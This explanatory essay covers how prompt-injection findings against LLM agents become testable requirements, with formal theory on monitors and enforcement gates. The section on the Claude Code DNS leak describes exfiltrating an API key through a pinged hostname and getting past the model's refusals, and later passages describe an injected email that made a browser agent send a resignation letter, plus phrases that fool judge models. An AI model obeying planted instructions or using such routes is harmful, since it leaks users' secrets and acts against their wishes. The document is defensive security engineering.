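# Turning red-team findings about LLM agents into testable system requirements

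## LLM agents, red-team findings and the limits of fixing them one by one

An LLM agent consists of a large language model and the software around it, which together carry out a task through repeated tool calls. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software, called scaffolding, gives the model the user's task and a description of the available tools. When the model writes a tool call, such as one to open a file, run a command or fetch a web page, the scaffolding runs it, appends the result to the text and sends all of the text back to the model for its next step. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or someone stops it. The agent's trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run.

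LLM agents can read private files and act on them, so people attack them, and companies employ red teams to look for weaknesses first. Red teams mostly report findings, which are recorded cases in which someone made the agent do something harmful. The natural response to a finding is a patch, a change that blocks that one case without stating what must hold in general. A more ambitious response is to derive from the finding a requirement on the whole system that a tester can check or a program can enforce, and that would also stop related attacks. Engineers in older fields have several methods for doing this, and researchers have recently begun to try them on agents. The argument for this extra work depends on how well patches work alone.

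### Prompt injection and the work of a red team

The best-known way to attack an agent is prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types malicious instructions to the agent. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in something the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a source file, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. People usually mean the indirect form when they talk about prompt injection against agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks for a summary of unread mail, one message contains an order to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger, and the agent obeys.

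*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and the security blog Embrace The Red, among others, traces the weakness to how models take input. Trusted instructions and untrusted data arrive in a single stream of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), and nothing at the source separates them. Developers can put markers around the untrusted data, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways past them.

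*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The American National Security Agency brought the practice to computers in the 1980s. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how an engagement runs in conventional computer security. The red team and the host organisation first agree on the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and what the team will deliver, typically a report and a demonstration. Afterwards, the team has to show that the weakness is real and argue how serious it is, and the host has to work with the team on a remedy.

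AI red teams often deliver only a set of attack prompts and an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful outcome. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use such prompt sets. They concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk tended to leave out the context of use, the kind of interaction and the particular user.

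### A secret inside a ping

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* is a first-hand account of one finding from May 2025. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that runs on a developer's own machine. It had a tool for reading files, which never needed permission inside the current project, and a tool for running shell commands, which normally did. Without the permission requirement for shell commands, instructions in any downloaded file could have made the agent run any program.

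While using the agent, the finder noticed that a few commands ran without the agent asking first, including `whoami`, which only prints the current user's name. The finder inferred that the program had a list of exceptions and found it by searching the code for `whoami`. The finder then gave the list to Claude itself and asked which entries an attacker could abuse. Claude picked out `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`.

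Ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds, can leak a secret. If the user gives it a name instead of a numerical address, the machine must first look the name up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. A lookup for any name under a domain can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, and the owner can read the name in the request. So an attacker who owns the domain and gets a secret into the first part of the name receives it when the lookup arrives, even if the ping itself gets no answer.

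In the demonstration, the agent read a source file that contained hidden instructions. It then took an API key (a password that programs use) from the file where the developer kept credentials, and pinged a hostname that contained the key. The developer saw no request for approval.

Claude refused the first, blunt attempts, but the finder got past the refusals by disguising which file the command targeted. Claude also refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use to catch leaked data, but an ordinary domain "just worked". Training had apparently tied that refusal to familiar domain names, and hardly at all to sending out a secret.

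The finder reported the leak on 26 May 2025 and proposed removing all four commands from the list, so that a person would have to approve them. Anthropic reported the leak fixed on 6 June, in version 1.0.4. The entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), attributes the leak to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10. It lists no known exploitation. Neither the blog post nor the catalogue entry describes the code change.

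### How developers patch

The quickest patch blocks a command or a string, for example by removing `ping` from the list of allowed commands or rejecting any text that contains the attacker's phrase. Developers can also tell the model to ignore orders it finds in files by adding a line to the system prompt, the instructions placed ahead of every conversation. This takes almost no effort, but it works only to the extent that the model obeys the line. A company that owns the model can also retrain it on the attack. A careful team adds a regression test, which replays the attack against each new version and raises an alarm if it succeeds again.

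OpenAI described its own loop of this sort in a December 2025 post about the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which the model clicks and types on the user's behalf. The company trained another language model as the attacker. When the attacker proposes an injection, a simulator predicts how the browser agent would react and returns the full trace, including reasoning that OpenAI does not show to outsiders. The attacker then revises the text and tries again before settling on a final version. One result was an email that directed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter.

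OpenAI retrains its browser agent on the attacks that currently succeed against it, and has released a model from one such round to all Atlas users. It also uses the attack traces to improve monitoring, the safety instructions and the safeguards around the model. OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Three months later, OpenAI put more weight on the surrounding software. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns against relying on input filters, because the better attacks now resemble ordinary office correspondence and spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie. One example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing. OpenAI advises limiting what a deceived agent can do. It describes a mechanism called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the agent is about to send something from the conversation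 to a third party, and then either ask the user or block the transfer. This is more than a patch for one attack, because it targets a kind of event, whatever text caused it.

The training loop also grew. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a much stronger attacker model. An early version discovered a family of injections that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The same injections succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on the finished attacker's output. Only 0.05% of what OpenAI classes as GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol.

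The meaning of such figures depends on the unit. OpenAI averages success rates over attempts in some tests, but in a comparison with human red-teamers it counts the scenarios broken. GPT-Red broke 84% of them and the humans broke 13%. A rate of 0.05% per attempt is an average of one success in two thousand attempts, which may be acceptable to an attacker who can send two thousand emails.

Still, retraining clearly does more than block a specific string. OpenAI measures these rates in held-out environments, so the model has learned something about the class of attack, though the rates don't show how broad that class is. OpenAI had used weaker precursors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3, but the finished GPT-Red still broke nearly every model it was tested against, up to and including GPT-5.5. Each round had hardened the models against the attacker used at the time,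 and a stronger attacker then found more attacks that worked.

### What happened to patched flaws in ordinary software

Conventional software has a longer record on this point. In 2019, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, began analysing zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Maddie Stone of Project Zero (2021) found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were close relatives of publicly known flaws. For the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants of previously patched flaws among 18 zero-days, including four variants of zero-days exploited in 2021. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days in all of 2022 were variants.

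Some of the variants seem easily avoidable. One Windows exploit differed from its predecessor in little more than the number of a message type. One attacker used the same method to exploit four flaws of the same type in Internet Explorer, and the original demonstration still worked after one of Microsoft's patches. Apple patched a memory error on the iPhone by checking whether a size was too large, but not whether it was too small. In WebKit, Safari's browser engine, a 2013 fix was undone in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022.

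According to Stone, vendors often block only the path that the demonstration took. She says a complete patch must be correct, so that nobody can exploit the flaw any longer, and comprehensive, so that it covers every place the same flaw occurs.

These totals are small and cover only detected exploits. Google also acknowledges that part of the rise may come from defenders getting better at recognising variants. The analogy with agents is also imperfect, because a programmer can find the faulty line in Internet Explorer, but nobody can find an equivalent line in a language model that makes it obey a comment in a file. Sinha and colleagues call such weaknesses unpatchable and advise red teams to report them as classes, with each working attack as an instance. If they are right, the comparison makes agents look easier to fix than they are, because a patch to the model can only block particular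 routes to a weakness, not remove it.

Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes another flaw in Anthropic's coding agent. The agent's web-fetching tool treated all of huggingface.co, a site that hosts AI models, as approved in advance, including pages an attacker controlled. The flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, so data could still leak this way when Anthropic closed the `ping` route in version 1.0.4. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* reports another DNS leak, in the closed environment where Claude runs code. Anthropic fixed that leak, but it later returned.

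### Attacking the model and missing the system

Some critics think the problem starts with what AI red teams choose to attack. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scoping the engagement, scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one kind of target and will take whichever route is easiest.

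The same authors object that researchers focus on small gains in attack success rate and give little thought to the harm a successful attack would cause. Researchers who study jailbreaks, which get a model to produce text that its rules forbid, often don't check whether the same text can be found with a web search. Findings also spread poorly between companies. OpenAI patched a method of extracting training data after researchers disclosed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

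Majumdar and colleagues similarly complain that red teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan but in AI has narrowed to looking for flaws in a model. They want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has caused no new problem. Without that, they think, the exercise is only for show. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and proposes that designers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules outside it. In the DNS leak, one of its eleven cases, the agent had more freedom to run shell commands than its work required, and nothing stopped the contents of a secret file from reaching an unknown domain.

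These are works of advocacy, and a count of published papers may not match what red teams do under contract. The criticism also does not fit all of OpenAI's recent work. GPT-Red attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, and made it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order, both of which anyone would recognise as harm. But the DNS leak supports the criticism. A team that tested only the model would have learned that Claude sometimes refuses to send secrets away and sometimes does not, but it would have missed the list of exempt commands, which was in the scaffolding.

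### Where a patch is enough

Patching individual flaws still makes sense. Anthropic closed the DNS leak in eleven days, and standard installations updated automatically. A full study of everything a coding agent might send over a network would have taken longer and left developers' keys exposed in the meantime. Google acknowledges this tension between protecting users quickly and fixing a flaw completely. It also reports that separate attackers increasingly rely on the same flaws, so one fix may well break several attackers' exploits.

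Sometimes the flaw is an isolated mistake, and deleting an entry from a list fully fixes it. The person who found the DNS leak went further and named four commands, though the demonstration needed only one. But unless someone records what was wrong with those four, a developer who later wants to add another command to the list can only guess whether it belongs there.

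## What makes a requirement verifiable

A developer who wants to add a command to Claude Code's list of exceptions needs to know what must stay true of every command on it, which engineers write down as a requirement. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need along with its constraints and conditions. "The agent must not leak secrets" fits that definition, but two testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether the agent had complied. To prevent that disagreement, an engineer has to separate what people want from what the software does, and then word the requirement so that a test or a program can decide whether the agent complied.

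### Requirement, specification and assumption

In 1997, the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published the best-known way to make this separation. They divide the world into the machine, which is the computer and program to be built, and the environment, which is the part of the world the machine is supposed to affect. Requirements concern only the environment, which Zave calls "the only thing" in requirements, not just the most important one. For example, a developer doesn't care what happens inside an agent's permission code as long as the keys stay private.

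The University of Waterloo course page *Terminology* condenses their definitions. A requirement describes the environment as people would like the machine to make it. An assumption describes the environment as it is regardless of what the machine does. A specification also describes something people want, but in terms that a programmer can implement directly. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives a practical test for a specification, which is whether a programmer can build the machine from it without learning more about the environment.

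One formula connects them:

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

In the formula *K*, *S* ⊢ *R*, *K* stands for the assumptions about the environment, *S* for the specification of the machine and *R* for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that the right side can be proved from the left, so if the environment behaves as *K* describes and the machine does what *S* describes, then *R* holds. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) describes the engineer's job as starting from *R* and finding a suitable *K* and *S*, after which only the implementation remains. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) applies the formula to systems with AI components and writes *S* in terms of inputs and outputs. For an LLM agent, the inputs are the user's messages, files and tool results, and the outputs are messages and tool calls.

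The DNS leak shows what the formula is good for. The following is a reconstruction from Claude Code's behaviour before the fix, not Anthropic's own wording:

- Requirement: no shell command carries an API key to a computer that the developer has not approved.
- Specification: the software runs a shell command without asking only if the command is on the list of exceptions.
- Assumptions: no command on the list can send data to another computer, and developers turn down any other command that would send a key away.

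The requirement follows. A command on the list cannot send anything, and the developer sees every other command first and turns it down if it would give a key away. Yet the key got out, and the software did exactly what the specification describes: `ping` was on the list, so it ran without a question. The assumption about the list was false. A tester who compared the software only with its specification would have passed it. (The assumption about developers looks shaky too, to anyone who has clicked through a dozen approval requests in an afternoon.)

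The huggingface.co flaw fits the same scheme. The false assumption was that no attacker could control a page on the site. In both cases, correcting only the permission code would have meant changing something that worked as intended. When an assumption turns out to be false, somebody also has to look for everything else that relied on it.

Unlike ordinary programs, agents raise the question of whether the language model belongs to the machine or to the environment. Although the model runs on a computer, it seems better to put it in the environment. Otherwise the specification has to contain sentences such as "the model ignores orders it finds in files", which no programmer can implement directly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly proposes treating the model as an untrusted component. The engineer then specifies the software around the model and assumes as little as possible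 about the model itself, ideally only that it may write any tool call. Claude's refusals in the DNS leak show the danger of assuming more, because an unfamiliar domain name could defeat the assumption that "Claude does not send secrets to strangers".

### From "resist prompt injection" to a sentence a system can fail

Verifiability is one of the characteristics that 29148 lists for a good requirement. *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024) paraphrases the criterion to mean that the wording must allow somebody to prove, or at best measure, that the system fulfils the requirement. *UOOR* (2025) quotes the standard's advice that "verifiability is enhanced when the requirement is measurable" and finds little guidance beyond it. *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from INCOSE, the professional society of systems engineers, adds that the approving authority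 has to be convinced. Verifiability is therefore partly a matter of agreement, since a customer and a supplier can settle in advance what evidence will count.

*The Anatomy of Requirements* (2019) treats "the query shall be processed in real time" as inadequate and a response time of one millisecond or less as better. *ReqSeek* (2026), a project that trains a model to recognise requirements in documents, uses sentence patterns in the style of 29148. One pattern consists of a subject, the word "shall", an action and a verifiable constraint. Its example is an invoice system that shall display a customer's pending invoices in order of due date, which anyone can check by looking at the screen.

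"The agent must resist prompt injection" has none of this. "The agent" could mean the model or the model with all its software. "Resist" doesn't correspond to any event that a tester could look for. If the model obeys a planted instruction and writes a harmful command, and the software then blocks the command, one tester will say that the agent resisted and another that it did not. The sentence also leaves out when the duty applies and how many failures are too many. For the DNS leak, a better wording might be:

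> After the agent opens a file that contains credentials, the command runner shall hold each command that would contact another computer, including one that only looks up a hostname, until the user approves it.

The requirement's subject is now the command runner, the part of the software that executes shell commands. The condition is that the agent has opened a credentials file. The observable is network traffic, which a tester can record outside the agent and compare with the record of approvals. The pass mark is 1,000 test runs with planted instructions in which the network log shows no contact without an earlier approval. With more runs, the test is likely to catch rarer failures.

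In Zave and Jackson's terms, this sentence is a specification because it concerns the software's own behaviour. It would still count as a requirement under the standard, which allows for requirements at different levels of a system. The sentence relies on its own assumptions, including that the runner can identify which files hold credentials and which commands contact other computers.

The new requirement does not mention `ping`, so it also covers `nslookup`, `host`, `dig` and any other command an attacker might use. It does not mention prompt injection either, so it also applies if the model sends the key away by mistake. But an agent could satisfy it and still obey a planted order to delete the developer's project. "Resist prompt injection" seemed to cover that case only because nobody had said what it covered. Replacing it takes a set of requirements, each tied to a particular harm.

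INCOSE's guide warns against some of the wordings that researchers use for agents, including "not", unachievable absolutes such as "never" and "always", and loose time words such as "eventually", "before" and "after". *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016), which derives a list of suspicious wordings from 29148, also flags negative statements because they can leave too much unspecified. This advice is sound for a pump, since no number of tests can show that a pump never fails. In software, however, a program can check every tool call before it runs and block the forbidden ones. "Never" then describes what the program does on each call, and a tester can inspect the program. The time words are not a problem once they are defined mathematically.

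### Safety properties and what a monitor can enforce

A rule about an agent's behaviour divides all possible traces into allowed and forbidden ones. Some forbidden traces reach a point where the rule is broken for good, whatever the agent does next. The part of the trace up to that point is a bad prefix. A rule is a safety property if every forbidden trace has a bad prefix. Formally, let *P* be the set of allowed traces. *P* is a safety property if, for every trace *x* outside *P*, there is a number *n* such that the first *n* steps of *x*, followed by any continuation *y*, form a trace outside *P*.

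"Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve harm. For example, the rule that the agent never writes the word "hello" is a safety property, because any run that breaks it has a bad prefix ending at the first "hello".

"The agent never emails the customer list" is a safety property, because the first such email completes a bad prefix. "The agent transfers money only after the user has approved the transfer" is also a safety property, because the first transfer without prior approval completes a bad prefix. Basin et al. (2012) classify access rules that depend on the history of a run as safety properties. "Every payment is always followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. However long the agent has gone without sending the confirmation, it could still send it at the next step, so no finite part of the trace can show whether the rule holds.

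*Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper by the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider, shows that a monitor that watches the steps of one running program and stops it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. Firewalls and the permission checks in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor also has no access to future steps. It must stop a run that has reached an unacceptable state, even if the next step would have fixed the problem, because the run might end before that step. Finally, whenever the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

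A requirement can be testable even if no monitor can enforce it. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A violation can be detected at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Similarly, a tester can measure whether an agent answers within thirty seconds, but no monitor can guarantee that it will.

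One of Schneider's example rules, which could also apply to a coding agent, forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program first reads a file. The second state does not permit sends, so the monitor stops the program if it then tries to send a message.

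The monitor can detect only the sends that its definition covers. Schneider warns that the definition must include every way to send a message, though some may be obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A name lookup by `ping` is an example of a buried one. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor. Otherwise, an agent that can edit files could rewrite its own list of permitted actions.

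### An email and payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts this theory to LLM agents. Ray's gate examines each proposed tool call before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Unlike Schneider's monitors, it can block a call without ending the run. But once the gate allows a call, such as one that sends an email, nobody can undo it.

Ray wants a gate to be sound, meaning that the calls it lets through never form a bad prefix, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a call in a trace that obeys the rule. Either property alone is of little use, because a gate can be sound for the rules in question by blocking every call, or transparent by allowing every call.

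Leaving aside rules that forbid every trace, Ray's Theorem 1 states that a gate of a given design can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is enough to recognise which partial traces are still good. Schneider's result sets an outer limit on what monitors can enforce, and Ray's theorem identifies what a gate of a given design can enforce within that limit.

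To enforce a safety property, the gate keeps track of the trace so far and refuses exactly those calls that would complete a bad prefix. For the other half of the proof, suppose that a gate could enforce a rule that isn't a safety property. Then some forbidden trace has no bad prefix, so after each of its steps there is still a way to continue that obeys the rule. If an agent proposes this trace one call at a time, the gate has to allow each call, because the agent could still go on to obey the rule and the gate must not block traces that obey it. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden trace, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces the rule.

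Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under three policies.

The transfer cap limits the total that the assistant may send to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient, starting at zero each day, and blocks any transfer that would take the counter over the cap. With a cap of $500, the gate allows transfers of $300 and $150 to the same recipient but blocks a further $100 that day, because the total would be $550. The date must come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could supply the date could give itself a new allowance at any time.

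This check is exact, but it covers only the policy as written, so an attacker with ten accounts gets ten allowances. The gap is in the policy, and it is easy to close once someone notices it, because Ray's gates can also count across all recipients.

The revocation policy forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user withdraws its access. To enforce this, the gate needs only one yes-or-no flag. The withdrawal sets the flag, and the gate blocks every later attempt to send.

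The remaining policy forbids emails that contain personal data to recipients who are not on an approved list. It is also a safety property, since the first forbidden email completes a bad prefix. The gate can check the recipient exactly, but determining whether the text contains personal data requires interpreting its meaning. For that, the gate relies on a judge, typically another language model, which sometimes errs. Theorem 1 takes the judge's answers as given, so a gate with flawless logic can still let a medical record go to an unapproved recipient if the judge misclassifies the text. An attacker can also target the judge directly. In Ray's tests, adding a short phrase about an administrator's prior approval made 8 of 11 judges miss more violations.

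A rule can also be precise and enforceable yet have no effect, because a mistake in it prevents any trace from breaking it. Ray proves that no program can correctly determine for every rule whether it has this flaw if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. If the counters only go up, and each rule compares them only with fixed numbers, then under some further restrictions a program can always determine this. The transfer cap and the revocation rule fall within these limits, as do most quotas and rate limits that a company would want.

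### Payments that need a confirmation

Theorem 1 rules out a gate for "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", and Ray shows why. When the assistant proposes a payment, blocking it may interfere with an assistant that was about to confirm. If the gate allows the payment, the money is sent and the assistant may never confirm. Nothing the gate can observe at that moment shows whether the assistant will confirm. Replacing the payment with another call does not help, because a different action would still interfere with an assistant that was going to confirm, and an equivalent payment could still go unconfirmed.

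A monitor could enforce this rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both. Theorists call such monitors edit automata. They must be able to delay actions without consequences, and a gate in front of an irreversible call can't do that if the agent needs the call's result before it continues.

Engineers can get part of what they want from a weaker, related rule. Schneider discusses a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can ensure that the seller's next action, if there is one, is to deliver the service, because any other action completes a bad prefix. It cannot ensure that the seller delivers, because the seller may stop acting. Likewise, a gate can refuse every other tool call after a payment until the assistant has sent the confirmation. If the assistant crashes before sending it, the payment stays unconfirmed, but the assistant has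 not broken the weaker rule.

It may be better to change the tools. If one tool both pays and sends the confirmation, the assistant can't do one without the other. An ordinary program, rather than the agent, is then responsible for sending the confirmation, and a tester can examine it like any other program. A deadline also makes the requirement easier to test. If a confirmation must follow within ten minutes, the requirement fails at a definite time, and a tester can find that failure in a log even though the gate could not have prevented it.

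### Why secrecy takes more than one trace

In full, the requirement behind the DNS leak is that an attacker learns nothing about the key. No single trace can show whether an agent obeys this requirement, even though it sounds like a "never" rule, because the answer depends on what the agent would have done with another key. Suppose an agent reads a key and then pings one of two ordinary websites. If it would have pinged the same site whatever the key was, it has revealed nothing. If it chooses the site based on whether the key begins with a letter or a digit, anyone who sees the lookup learns something about the key. The trace can be the same in both cases.

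Computer scientists call the strict version of this requirement noninterference. It holds if an outside observer sees the same thing in any two runs whose inputs differ only in the secret. Because a language model makes random choices, comparing two runs requires either keeping those choices fixed or measuring how often each outcome occurs.

Schneider concluded that a monitor that watches one run cannot enforce this policy exactly, because the policy applies to the set of all a system's possible runs. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named such policies hyperproperties. Forbidding more runs can never make a system violate a safety property, but it can break secrecy. For example, if an agent picks between two websites at random, its choice reveals nothing about the key. But if the only runs still allowed are those in which the site matches the key in some pattern, the choice reveals part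 of the key.

Schneider points out that monitors said to enforce secrecy actually enforce a stricter rule that implies it. The rule against sending after reading a file is an example. If two runs differ only in the file's contents, with all random choices the same, the program behaves identically in both until it opens the file, because nothing it does before then can depend on the contents. After that, it sends nothing in either run. An observer of its messages therefore can't tell the runs apart, even though the monitor never compares them.

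Information flow control refines this idea with labels. The software labels each piece of data by sensitivity or origin, and anything computed from several pieces gets the strictest of their labels. A gate checks whether each outgoing message's label allows it to go to its destination. In the DNS leak, the key would have carried the label "secret", the hostname built from it would have inherited that label, and the gate would have blocked the lookup.

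The labels are coarser for a language model than for an ordinary program, where an analyst can often trace which variables went into a result. Every earlier piece of text may influence what the model writes later, so a cautious system has to label everything the model writes after reading the key. If an agent opens a configuration file containing the key and then tries to download a harmless software package, the system blocks the download, even though the agent would have made the same request without the key. The user can approve the download as an exception, but secrecy then depends on the user's judgement. Alternatively, the designer can keep the key out of the model's text by having the model write a placeholder, which the surrounding software replaces with the real key only when it contacts the service that the key belongs to.

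### Requirements that resist formalisation

Counters, flags and labels are easy to specify, so a team that insists on verifiable requirements may end up requiring only what they can express. OpenAI's example of the browser agent that sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive shows how much this could leave out. The letter would have passed Ray's three policies, because the chief executive would surely have been on the list of approved recipients, no money moved, and the user had not revoked anything. It was harmful because the user had never wanted to resign, which counters, flags and labels do not record.

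The standard distinguishes requirements verification, which checks that requirements are well formed, from requirements validation, which confirms that they define the system people actually want. A list of only caps and flags might do very well in verification but badly in validation.

A requirement about meaning, such as "The assistant sends no email that its user would not have wanted," can still be tested once people agree on who labels the emails, which situations the test draws on and what share of unwanted emails is too high. The test produces an estimate with a margin of error, which INCOSE's criterion allows if the approving authority accepts it as evidence. Ray also proves that a developer can use examples of known violations to set a fallible judge's threshold so that the expected share of runs with an undetected violation stays below a chosen level. In some cases, the only way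 to achieve this is to block everything. The proof assumes that the violations that occur in use resemble the examples. This may be reasonable for an agent's own mistakes, but it is much harder to justify for attacks, because an attacker can keep rewriting an email until the judge lets it through.

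## From one attack to the condition that allowed it

The requirement for Claude Code's command runner was fairly easy to word, because the person who found the DNS leak had published how it worked. Most findings come with less explanation. A red team has a trace of a successful attack, which proves only that this agent, in this setup, could do this harm at least once. The trace does not show whether the same words would work on another model, whether other words would work on the same agent, or what an engineer should change. Before writing a requirement, someone has to explain why the attack succeeded and test that explanation.

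### What one successful attack contains

In the DNS leak, the attack text was the instructions in the source file. The mechanism was that the agent treated those instructions as part of its task, read the key and put it into a hostname. The harm was that a stranger could obtain the key. The enabling condition was that `ping` ran without anyone's approval.

An attacker can easily change the text, and many texts can use the same mechanism. The developer controls neither the text nor the mechanism, but does control the list of exceptions that allowed the attack, so that condition is the natural subject for a requirement.

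Most attacks have several enabling conditions. The leak also needed an agent that could read the credentials file and a machine that would look up any name on the internet. If either had been missing, the key would have stayed private. Calling one condition "the" cause is partly a choice, and it makes sense to choose one that the developer can change and that other attacks also need.

### Removing a condition and rerunning the attack

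A counterfactual test checks a supposed enabling condition. The tester removes the condition, keeps everything else the same, reruns the attack and sees whether it fails. For the DNS leak, the tester takes `ping` off the list, gives the same version of the agent the same source file and a dummy key, and watches the attacker's name server for a lookup.

Language model outputs vary randomly, so one failed rerun proves little. An attack that works half the time will fail all five runs in about one of every 32 sets of five. The tester therefore has to repeat the attack many times, both with and without the condition.

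The change must also be narrow. Unplugging the machine from the network would stop the leak too, but it would stop most of the agent's useful work, so the tester should rerun some ordinary tasks as well.

A more serious problem is that the recorded text may depend on details an attacker could easily change. If the planted instructions name `ping`, they may fail once `ping` needs approval, while the same instructions with `nslookup` would still work. The rerun shows only that the condition was necessary for this text to work. To find out whether it was necessary for the attacker's goal, the tester has to let an attacker revise the text after the change.

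It also helps to write down a falsifier beforehand, meaning an observation that would prove the explanation wrong. Suppose the explanation is that the key escaped because `ping` ran without approval. A falsifier would be that a lookup containing the key still arrives when `ping` requires approval and nobody has given it. Without one, it is easy to adjust the explanation after each run to fit the result.

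Language models cannot yet be relied on to read a trace and name the cause of a failure. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing with Insights*, using ordinary agent failures, not attacks. The best model they tried without extra help, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, correctly identified the type of failure only 18.15% of the time. Their tool turns the trace into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, then checks the graph for particular kinds of error. On traces from hand-built agent systems, it found the step that caused the failure in 22% to 34% of cases, depending on the model.

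Part of the difficulty is that the first mistake in a trace may be harmless, because a capable agent often corrects itself. To get traces with a known cause, Bi and colleagues reversed the counterfactual test by taking successful runs and inserting a fault that made the task fail.

### What a record must contain

Nobody can rerun an attack without knowing how the system was set up. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) illustrates this with EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden commands could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. The public advisories describe what happened but not why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the commands for the user's request, or it may have recognised that they did not come from the user and obeyed anyway. An engineer would probably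 fix these two faults differently.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep three kinds of information. Activity logs record all inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, including the model's written reasoning, though this does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. System documentation covers training, scaffolding and recent changes. Tool information includes each tool's version and its state before, during and after the incident. A rerun also needs the exact model version, the random seeds and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

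*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar list for security incidents, drawn up with the help of 23 experts. It adds the messages between agents, the chain of people and agents that passed the task on, and a record of everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory. It also separates the tools an agent could have used from those it did use, and the autonomy its design allowed from the autonomy it exercised.

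In the DNS leak, the trace contained only `ping`, the command the agent used. An engineer needed the list of exceptions to find the other three commands that were available, so it matters to distinguish available tools from used ones.

Such records are expensive to keep, and they can expose secrets if they leak. A full log of the DNS leak, for example, contains the API key. Deleting records too early is also risky, because attackers can plant instructions in an agent's memory long before they take effect. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six months for which European law requires some logs to be kept may be too short. They leave open how to tell whether an incident generalises, which anyone writing a requirement has to decide.

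### The DNS leak at four levels

Each of these rules would have stopped the recorded leak:

- Ping rule: `ping` needs the user's approval.
- Approval rule: any command that contacts an outside name needs the user's approval.
- Destination rule: network traffic goes only to listed destinations.
- Secrecy rule: data from secret files never reaches an unlisted destination.

The ping rule stops every leak through `ping`, however the attacker words the instructions. It adds little work, since a developer who asks whether a server is running only has to click once. But the attacker can switch to `nslookup`.

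The approval rule closes that gap. It also covers `curl`, a data-transfer command that attackers could use to extract secrets from another coding agent, Devin. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes leaks through Devin's browser and through the addresses of images it displayed. The approval rule would miss both because neither uses a shell command. It would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, including installing packages, fetching code and running tests that call a remote service. A developer who has to approve all of these will probably stop reading the requests, and the rule will then protect very little.

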